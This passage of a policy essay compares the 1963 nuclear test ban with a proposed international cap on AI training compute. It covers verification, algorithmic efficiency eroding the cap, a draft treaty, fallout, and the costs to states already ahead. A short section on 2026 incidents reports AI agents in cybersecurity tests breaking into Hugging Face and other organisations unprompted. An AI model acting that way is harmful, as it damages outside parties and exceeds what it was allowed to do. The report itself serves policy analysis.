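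A test ban needs mainly the second kind, since governments carry out nuclear tests themselves. A training cap would probably need both, because private companies do most of the training. The American government would have to monitor American companies, and China would have to check that Washington was doing so honestly and was not running a secret project of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this second task.

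Panda and McKeon add that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI. The dispute over underground tests partly supports their view, though better seismometers would have eased that dispute.

### Separating compliance from secrets

Data collected to check compliance can also reveal unrelated information. In an essay for War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Regular reports from the chips could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. A rival could combine this data with satellite images and hiring records, or store it until better AI systems could extract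 more from it.

Daley's answer is a requirement called filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collects, stores and passes on. This builds on Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control over what an instrument collects. For example, a power meter's full readings would reveal when a run started, when it stopped and how often it broke down. A sealed meter that reported only whether training was under way would reveal much less, but the verifier would have to trust the seal and would have little other evidence to check when the result was in doubt.

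Monitoring stations for nuclear tests largely avoid this problem. Seismic waves recorded abroad reveal roughly where an explosion happened and how large it was, but very little about the weapon's design. AI monitors would have to be designed to detect a training run without exposing its secrets, and whether they could do so against a determined government is still conjecture, according to War on the Rocks. Daley also expects that as software gets better at spotting banned runs, it will get better at extracting secrets from the same data.

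A low cap on training compute is harder to check than a high one, and harder to accept. A verifier can rule out a run of 5×10^26 FLOP by confirming that no single job took up a large share of a site's capacity for weeks or months. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP requires accounting for almost every chip-hour at every large site, including sites that do military or intelligence work.

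## Whether a training run is as necessary a step as a test

Even a cap that verifiers could check would achieve little if developers could build the same models without exceeding it. Test bans have a similar weakness, because some bombs work without a test. Limiting one step in a technology's development holds back the rest only if that step is a chokepoint, one that developers must pass, cannot easily replace, and that others can restrict. A chokepoint has four marks:

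- It is necessary: developers cannot make the product without it.
- It is discrete: it has a clear start and finish, so everyone can tell whether it has happened.
- Its inputs are scarce, so others can withhold them.
- It is hard to replace, even for developers with a strong reason to look for another way.

### Which bombs need a test

Nobody had tested the Hiroshima bomb's design before the United States used it on 6 August 1945. The bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to form a supercritical mass. Laboratory measurements had made its designers confident it would work, and they had too little enriched uranium to use any in a test. South Africa later built six gun-type bombs and dismantled them around 1990. It never tested one, unless it caused the flash of 1979, whose origin is disputed.

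A gun design brings two pieces of plutonium together too slowly if the plutonium comes from a reactor, because it contains an isotope that splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together. Implosion is fast enough, but the explosives must squeeze the core evenly from every side. The designers were unsure enough about this that they used scarce plutonium for a test in New Mexico in July 1945, before the United States used the design on Nagasaki.

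Gun-type bombs are also heavy and wasteful. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split. By public estimates, the W88, an American thermonuclear warhead for submarine missiles, weighs less than 360 kilograms and has a yield of about 475 kilotons, which is nearly 400 times as much energy per kilogram as the Hiroshima bomb.

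Such a light design has little margin for error, because a weak fission explosion may fail to ignite the fusion fuel. In the Castle Koon test of 1954, designers expected about a megaton and got 110 kilotons because the fusion stage barely burned. Without the test, they might have deployed a weapon with about a ninth of its expected yield.

Testing is necessary for advanced nuclear weapons but not for crude ones. A country with enough enriched uranium can build a gun-type bomb without testing it, so the chokepoint is the uranium. For compact and thermonuclear weapons, a test was once the only way to show whether a design worked. Each test was a single explosion that used up fissile material few states could make.

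### How weapons laboratories learned to do without

Tests have since become easier to replace. After 1992 the American laboratories turned to computer simulation, supported by experiments that each reproduce one part of a nuclear explosion. They use subcritical experiments to study how plutonium behaves under shock and lasers to study how fusion fuel burns. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules from fusion, about as much energy as 750 grams of TNT.

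These methods work best for a country that has already tested a great deal. American designers check their software against records of more than 1,000 explosions, which a newcomer does not have. They have used the software mainly to maintain old designs. The United States has kept its warheads in service for more than 30 years without a nuclear test explosion, but it has not deployed a completely new design in that time.

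Limits on the size of tests also became somewhat less restrictive as designers learned more. Both superpowers began to observe the 150-kiloton limit in 1976. When American engineers developed the W88 warhead in the 1980s, they could not test it at its full yield of 475 kilotons, so they relied on smaller tests and calculated the rest. By then, designers could learn more from a 150-kiloton test than they could in 1976.

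### A test checks a design, but training makes the product

Training is a more necessary step than testing in the sense that a developer cannot get a working model without it. An untrained model has only random parameters and produces gibberish. Engineers can build a bomb without testing it, though they may be unsure how well it will work. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without a prior nuclear test of its design.

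A training cap limits how much computation a run can use rather than banning training, and nobody knows of a fixed amount of computation that a given capability requires. A cap can therefore block the capabilities that governments worry about only as long as those capabilities depend on very large runs.

The difference also makes a missed violation more serious. A state that hides a nuclear test gains knowledge but must still spend months or years manufacturing the weapons, whereas a developer that hides a training run has a finished model as soon as the run ends and can run as many copies as its chips allow.

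Training is also less discrete than testing. A developer can pause a run, save the parameters, resume months later and add new phases. Much of the work also happens outside the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on these final runs, as a share of all the computation they bought for research and development:

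| Company | Spending on R&D computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released. These shares have wide margins of error, and they measure spending instead of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. A cap on single runs would still leave much of the other work legal, because many experiments are far smaller than the final run. Developers also learn from that work how to get more from each FLOP.

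The strongest case for treating AI training as a point of control is that it depends on scarce inputs. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the lithography machines used to print them. But developers use the same chips for training, experiments and inference. Scarcity therefore makes chips easier to control, but it helps governments enforce a training cap only if they also know how developers are using the chips.

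### Substitutes for a larger run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that developers can improve a model without a larger final training run. Earlier GPT models had each taken roughly 100 times as much computation as the generation before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it outperformed that model on many tasks, including coding.

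Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training, the initial phase, as for everything afterwards. From about September 2024, new techniques made the later phases much more productive. For example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later phases could now get similar performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from task to task.

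This saving may not recur. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase computation for the later phases of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, computation for these phases would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training to the same size in eight months, and further growth would require much larger runs overall. In September 2025, about a year before GPT-6 appeared, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its final run shrank. A cap on total training would also count reinforcement learning, so developers could use the technique to do more under the cap but would still be bound by it.

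Extra computation at inference escapes a training cap entirely. A model can reason at greater length before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten independent attempts, and that software can recognise a correct answer. In 20 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent.

If the model has a trillion active parameters and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the 20 attempts need about 4×10^17 FLOP. A laboratory could attempt 25 million problems this way before using 10^25 FLOP. That is little computation for a government with a few thousand important problems, but a lot for a company that answers billions of routine questions. The method also fails when the model never finds the answer, or when nobody can tell which answer is right. Inference can therefore replace some training,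 mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming where computers can check the results.

A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, the American company Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

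6 × 10^11 × 2.6×10^10 ≈ 1.6×10^22 FLOP,

using the formula for training computation but counting the parameters as 10^11. That is less than a six-hundredth of a cap of 10^25. The student model would already have had its own pre-training, which costs far more.

Distillation helps developers catch up, but it requires a stronger model to learn from. If every country kept to a cap, developers could still distill from existing models above it, but no new ones would appear. There is also little evidence on how much developers behind the frontier gain. Denain and Wu expected these companies to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not.

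AI capabilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that the best open models able to run on a personal computer match the capabilities of frontier models within about a year. But running a model takes far less computation than training it, so this does not show that anyone could train such models on small machines.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at a cap of C FLOP does the work that would take C × g^t FLOP today. With g = 3, a cap of 10^25 does the work of

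10^25 × 3^3 = 2.7×10^26 FLOP

after three years. With g = 6, the figure is about 2.2×10^27. The first cap has in effect risen 27-fold and the second 216-fold, though neither number in the law has changed.

The threefold rate comes from an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the analysis's finding that the necessary pre-training computation halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of about 6.3 to 1.8.

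The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined scores from 38 tests into a single measure of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability a model gains from more computation and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly saving in logarithms, so the saving itself is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

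That estimate depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could calculate for only three families of models. The oldest family implies a fivefold annual saving, the next a fourfold saving and the newest a twentyfold saving. The researchers trusted the last figure least but had no strong reason to drop it, and they put the range at a factor of 1 to 50 a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates can change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

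A more basic objection is that savings in computation may depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. At the smallest sizes, the modern methods they tested needed only about 8 times less computation than a design from before 2017. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, they estimated a 3,360-fold saving, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Most of that saving came from two changes that save more as runs grow: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

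If so, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from developers using more computation each year. A cap that stopped runs from growing would then slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. It might also slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that helps only in very large runs can look unremarkable in small ones.

The table shows what each rate would do to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

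| Yearly saving | After three years, the cap does the work of | Cap needed by then to keep its original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 9.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7×10^26 | 3.7×10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2×10^27 | 4.6×10^22 |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the first row could overstate the erosion, because the rate comes from years when runs were growing quickly. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. They also did not test reinforcement learning or better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design since 2019 with improvements in collecting and filtering text, and found that the improvements in text accounted for more of the progress. They caution against concluding that work on models was unimportant. A cap on large runs would do little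 to stop developers from choosing better text.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, have drafted a treaty that takes this erosion seriously. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training:

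- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues set the upper threshold, 10^24 FLOP, below what developers were already using, to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3×10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold by mid-2025. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a legal run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

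Many of the larger models are already public, and no treaty can recall them. The draft therefore prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, this allows an extra 1 per cent, roughly the proportion in Epoch AI's example of a tenfold saving. So the limit might permit large improvements, unless inspectors refused to approve the newer techniques.

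Governments would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. On the draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so small unmonitored clusters look fairly harmless for now. If the computation needed to train a given model fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years the same chips could do in 27 days what now takes two years. If it fell to a sixth each year, they would need less than four days.

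To prevent this, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less computation from the start.

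### What limits on research concede

Scher and colleagues propose limits on research as well as training, which concedes that limiting training runs is not enough by itself. They write that if only computation were limited, capabilities could still improve through better algorithms. The negotiators in 1963 could deny weapons laboratories some evidence from tests without restricting their other work. If a training cap left research unrestricted, AI laboratories could work on algorithms that would make the cap obsolete.

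The concession also means that inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on, which is what made weapons research so hard to limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They propose interviews, whistleblower programmes, auditors inside risky organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. None of their precedents for restricting research, which include American secrecy laws and a voluntary agreement among biologists in 1975, is a treaty under which rivals inspected each other's laboratories.

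A supporter of a cap who opposes limits on research can reply that governments could keep lowering the cap. The draft allows for this, but either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction. The head of the draft's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds every year, the two countries would have to agree to cut the cap by the same proportion each year. It would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years.

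Each cut to the cap would also make it harder to check, and satellites are already of little use at 10^24 FLOP. It would bring more universities and small companies under the prohibition. A yearly schedule of cuts also couldn't anticipate a jump in efficiency like the transformer, which regulators might notice only after someone had used it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may take over much of the research on algorithms, which could make efficiency improve even faster.

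A cap on training compute can delay more capable models even as more efficient training methods weaken it. Suppose that governments never lowered a cap of 10^24 FLOP and placed no limits on research. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a legal run could match what 10^27 FLOP can do today after about 6.3 years. If it fell sixfold each year, that would take about 3.9 years. It would take longer if these efficiency gains depend on training runs getting larger. Several years might be enough for a government that wanted time to prepare, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

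## Fallout as a harm shared across borders

Governments had a reason to stop atmospheric tests even if a ban did nothing to slow weapons development. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive particles that come down as fallout on people who have no part in the arms race. Some live in neutral countries, and others are citizens of the country that set off the bomb. In the 1950s fallout reached them in peacetime, and scientists could measure it in their bodies.

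The harm from fallout was separate from the danger of nuclear war. A war might never happen, and a test ban could make one less likely only indirectly, by slowing the arms race or improving relations. Fallout was already reaching people, and ending atmospheric tests would stop most new fallout whatever happened to the arsenals. Even people who believed that hydrogen bombs kept the peace could therefore object to tests that contaminated milk.

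No country could fully protect its people from fallout by itself. The largest explosions lifted debris into the stratosphere, and winds spread it around the hemisphere before rain and snow brought it down over the following months and years. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that Soviet tests produced more than half of the total yield of atmospheric tests and American tests about a third. If only the United States had stopped testing, Soviet debris would still have fallen on American farms.

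### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

When the United States set off the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was 160 kilometres to the east. Its crew saw a flash, and radioactive ash later fell on the boat. The voyage home took two weeks. All 23 men had radiation sickness, with vomiting, blisters and, after a week, hair loss. *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor* gives their doses as 1.7 to 6.9 grays. Without treatment, about 4 grays to the whole body kills half of those exposed. One man died on the 207th day. Most Japanese people blamed the bomb for his death, but American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

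Fallout from Bravo also reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that screening in the 1990s found 30 thyroid cancers among 3,709 Marshallese born before the test, about 60 per cent of those still alive. That count alone does not show how many of the cancers were caused by radiation.

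The sea carried the contamination further, and a Japanese research ship found radioactive surface water up to 2,000 kilometres from Bikini, according to *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna at the docks, and about 30 million people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. In 1955 the American government paid Japan $2 million in compensation without accepting legal liability.

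### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

The Lucky Dragon's crew were harmed because of where they were fishing. Strontium-90, a product of fission, affected far more people at far lower doses. It loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years, and the body treats it much like calcium. Grass takes it up from the soil, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones. About half of the strontium-90 in people's diets came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri.

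The American government had studied the problem in secret. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, measured strontium-90 in bones from autopsies without asking the families. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed using baby teeth, which children lose anyway. The St. Louis committee began collecting them that December.

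Volunteers for the St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Parents sent in the completed form with their child's tooth, and the child got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service gave the dental school at Washington University $197,454 to measure the strontium in the teeth. The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. An early paper from the survey, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, reported that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Researchers could therefore use lost teeth to estimate strontium-90 in the bones of living children, which they could not sample.

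Accounts differ on how much strontium levels rose. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey announced in 1963 that they had increased thirty-fold since 1951. Mangano gives a fifty-fold difference between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. Washington University gives a hundred-fold rise among children born from 1945 to 1965, but the Missouri Encyclopedia gives that figure only as a projection of what would have happened if testing had continued. These ratios depend heavily on the starting year, because levels were close to zero before the large tests, and they don't measure how dangerous the strontium was.

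The dates also limit what the survey can have achieved. The Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably helped bring about Eisenhower's suspension of tests, but the suspension began on 31 October 1958, before the survey did. Children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured the shed teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. The physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty, but only after the treaty had been negotiated. Washington University says that early results helped persuade Kennedy to negotiate, but cites no evidence from him or his advisers.

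Scientists in neutral Switzerland found the same contamination. They measured strontium-90 in the teeth of children born from 1950 onwards, according to *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*. A government that distrusted American or Soviet figures could take its own measurements.

### The dispute over low doses

Nobody doubted that the Lucky Dragon's crew had received dangerous doses. Most people's doses from fallout were thousands of times smaller, and scientists disagreed about whether such doses did any harm. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission compared them with natural radiation from rocks and cosmic rays, which people accept without thinking about it. Critics assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose and never quite reaches zero. On that assumption,

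expected deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose.

As an invented example, suppose that 3 billion people each receive an extra thousandth of a sievert (a unit that weights radiation by its effect on the body) and that the risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert. Then

3×10^9 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 150,000 deaths.

Each person's added risk of fatal cancer is one in 20,000, which across 3 billion people comes to 150,000 deaths. From the same arithmetic, an official could call the risk negligible and a critic could call the deaths intolerable. If doses below some threshold are harmless, the true number could be zero. Researchers could not determine the number from health records, because several hundred million of those people would die of cancer anyway.

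In 1956 a committee of geneticists at the National Academy of Sciences concluded that even small doses of radiation could cause harmful mutations. The Academy also found that Americans received much more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout. But patients usually agree to an X-ray and expect to benefit from it, whereas nobody had asked parents in St. Louis to consent to the strontium from fallout.

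The number of cancer deaths caused by fallout remains uncertain. Mangano cites a 2002 federal estimate of 15,000 in the United States, or about one for every 12,000 people alive there in 1960, but notes that it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The organisation he runs, which campaigns on radiation and health, compared surviving teeth from the survey and found more than twice as much strontium-90 in those of donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 as in those of healthy donors. Mangano says that these studies are not conclusive.

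### Did fallout produce the treaty?

Bravo made testing an international issue. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on tests. In the 1956 US election the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests and called strontium-90 "the most dreadful poison in the world". He lost heavily, but the next year Eisenhower endorsed a conditional test ban, partly because of public concern about health, as Kimball and Boese report. *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), by the historian Robert Divine, covers the American debate from 1954 to 1960.

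Another historian, Toshihiro Higuchi, argues in *Political Fallout* (2020) that the ban started as an arms control measure and acquired a second purpose, stopping radioactive pollution. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, on the website atomicarchive.com, goes further and says that after tests resumed in 1961, public concern about fallout finally forced the governments to negotiate. But they had been negotiating since 1958, so the new fallout at most helped them finish.

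The argument that fallout led to the test ban treaty assumes that public pressure was strong enough to change what governments did. Events in 1961 and 1962 count against this. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, but Moscow, which had just resumed testing, refused. Lawmakers and the military pressed Kennedy to respond in kind, and he resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year, after eight years of argument about fallout. Even in 1963 Kennedy thought he had to build public support to get the treaty through the Senate, which would hardly have been necessary if voters had forced it on him.

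The treaty's text suggests that fallout played a larger part. Its preamble states the aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". It also prohibits underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border, a rule that makes little sense as a way to slow weapons development. Most of the banned tests also spread fallout, although little would have reached the ground from a test in deep space.

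A ban on tests that spread fallout also needed no inspections, and Khrushchev gave this as his reason for accepting it in July 1963. Fallout and ease of verification are hard to separate as explanations for the ban, because the debris that contaminated milk was also what foreign aircraft collected to prove a test had taken place. Moving a test underground reduced the fallout and made the test harder to identify.

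Events after the treaty suggest that fallout influenced its form more than its strategic purpose. Atmospheric fallout declined, but testing continued underground. Kimball and Boese find that public pressure for a comprehensive ban eased once the most visible part of the arms race had gone. If people had objected mainly to new weapons, underground tests should have angered them nearly as much as atmospheric ones.

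Opposition lasted longer in the South Pacific. France carried out 41 atmospheric tests in Polynesia, followed by 147 underground tests that ended in 1996. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* describes opposition in neighbouring countries throughout the testing, including boycotts of French goods. Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil set up their own laboratories to measure the fallout. This suggests that people near a test site may keep objecting after the tests move underground.

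### AI incidents in 2026

Like fallout, some AI incidents of 2026 harmed outsiders in peacetime. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

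Investigators could count the systems affected by a break-in, much as dentists could measure strontium in teeth. But a company can remove malicious software and repair the damage, whereas strontium-90 stays in bone for years and builds up with each test. Break-ins also affect particular organisations, while fallout reached almost every child who drank milk.

Governments may not need a treaty to deal with such incidents. American law could require American companies to isolate their tests, whatever China did. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

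An article in Foreign Affairs, which the Romanian news site Digi24 describes in *Norocul se poate epuiza*, argues that the danger from AI remains abstract. AI incidents are remote from most people's daily lives and have not caused large-scale damage, so they are unlikely by themselves to create lasting pressure for oversight. Fallout was once abstract too, since nobody could see or taste strontium-90. It became concrete when scientists measured it in milk and teeth, and people heard about the measurements from their own schools and dentists. Nobody has comparable measurements of how AI incidents have affected ordinary households.

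### What the polls can show

Americans are nevertheless uneasy about AI. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

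This unease predates the incidents. In February, months before the attack on Hugging Face, 63 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent. The polls used different wording, so their results do not form a trend. For example, Pew recorded 16 per cent as "not sure", and excluding them would raise its figure to 75 per cent (63 ÷ 84). To learn whether the incidents changed opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after them.

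People also have different reasons for wanting AI to slow down. One truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A training cap would not stop companies from using existing models to automate his work. Few Americans think either party handles AI better, so it is unclear which politicians would gain by acting on the unease. Stevenson's losing campaign in 1956 still preceded a change of policy, but he had asked voters to support a specific limit.

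### Where the harm comes from

Every atmospheric test produced fallout, so banning those tests removed the harm at its source. Training a model to predict text injures nobody outside the data centre. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* argues that the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse models that companies have released. The July attack on Hugging Face does not fit that description, because the agents were still in a test and nobody had told them to attack. But the agents' behaviour caused the damage, rather than their training, and a cap on the FLOP used to train them would have prevented it only if smaller models could not have done the same.

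Training and behaviour are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, where a model may practise by acting on computer systems. If it can reach the internet, it could break into an outside system before training ends. Data centres also cause problems for their neighbours, including noise and demand for power, and became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. These problems are more like fallout, since they occur whenever the chips are running. But they are mostly local, and a company that hit a training cap could keep the same chips running for inference.

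AI developers could respond to the incidents much as the nuclear powers responded to fallout, by containing the harm and continuing their work. They could cut test systems off from the internet, watch agents more closely and delay the release of models that misbehave. If these measures worked, outsiders would be safer and the public would have less reason to demand a limit on training, while models kept getting larger.

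## What a test ban cost the states already ahead

Fallout gave governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests, but they had known about it since 1954 and kept testing. Their willingness to stop also depended on what they would lose. By August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had each carried out more than 200 tests, and the treaty left them free to continue underground.

A test ban can cost a state something in three senses:

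- The absolute cost is what its own designers would have learned from the banned tests.
- The relative cost is the ground it loses to a rival. If a ban takes two years of progress from both sides, each pays an absolute cost but neither pays a relative one.
- The marginal value of a test is what one more explosion would add to what designers already know. As it falls, so does the cost of giving up a test.

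Officials in Washington usually worried that a test ban would hold back the United States more than the Soviet Union. *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, written during the moratorium that ended in 1961, recommended preparing to test again. Robert McNamara feared that the Soviet Union would test while the United States abstained.

### Hundreds of explosions

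The Arms Control Association gives these yearly counts:

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Of these, in 1961 and 1962 | Tests in all of 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 106 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 138 | 0 |
| Britain | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 6 | 3 | 3 |

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, the United States had conducted between 300 and 347 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union had conducted 221.

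If designers learn roughly the same amount each time their total number of tests doubles, France would have learned as much from its next six tests as the United States from its next 300.

American progress looks something like this. By the end of 1958, after 194 tests, American designers could get 23 megatons from a bomb about as heavy as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or roughly 1,500 times as much energy. The next 106 tests brought much smaller gains for most weapons. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), which the agency's director gave a few days before the signing, estimated how much energy each side could get from a thermonuclear weapon of a given weight. Converted to megatons, the estimates were:

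| Weight | US before 1961 | US after 1962 | Soviet before 1961 | Soviet after 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 lb (270 kg) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 lb (910 kg) | 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4,000 lb (1,800 kg) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 lb (4,500 kg) | 23 | 23 | none known | 29 |
| 25,000 lb (11,300 kg) | none known | none known | none known | 100 |

Several of these gains were still large, and the lightest American warheads, at about 100 pounds, improved tenfold. Another test was much less valuable than it had been in the 1940s, but it still had some value.

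Extra yield was also becoming less useful. The briefing estimated how close an explosion had to be to severely damage the silo of a Minuteman, an American long-range missile. The distance was 0.7 kilometres for 1.2 megatons, 1.4 for 9 megatons and 3.1 for 100 megatons. It grows roughly with the cube root of the yield:

(100 ÷ 1.2)^(1/3) ≈ 4.4

A bomb's reach grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb 83 times as powerful reaches only about 4.4 times as far. By the same rule, making a missile land 20 per cent closer to its target helps as much as nearly doubling its yield (1 ÷ 0.8^3 ≈ 1.95). The Pentagon assumed the same, according to Time's *Defense*. Engineers could improve a missile's aim without any nuclear tests.

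### McNamara's case and the military's price

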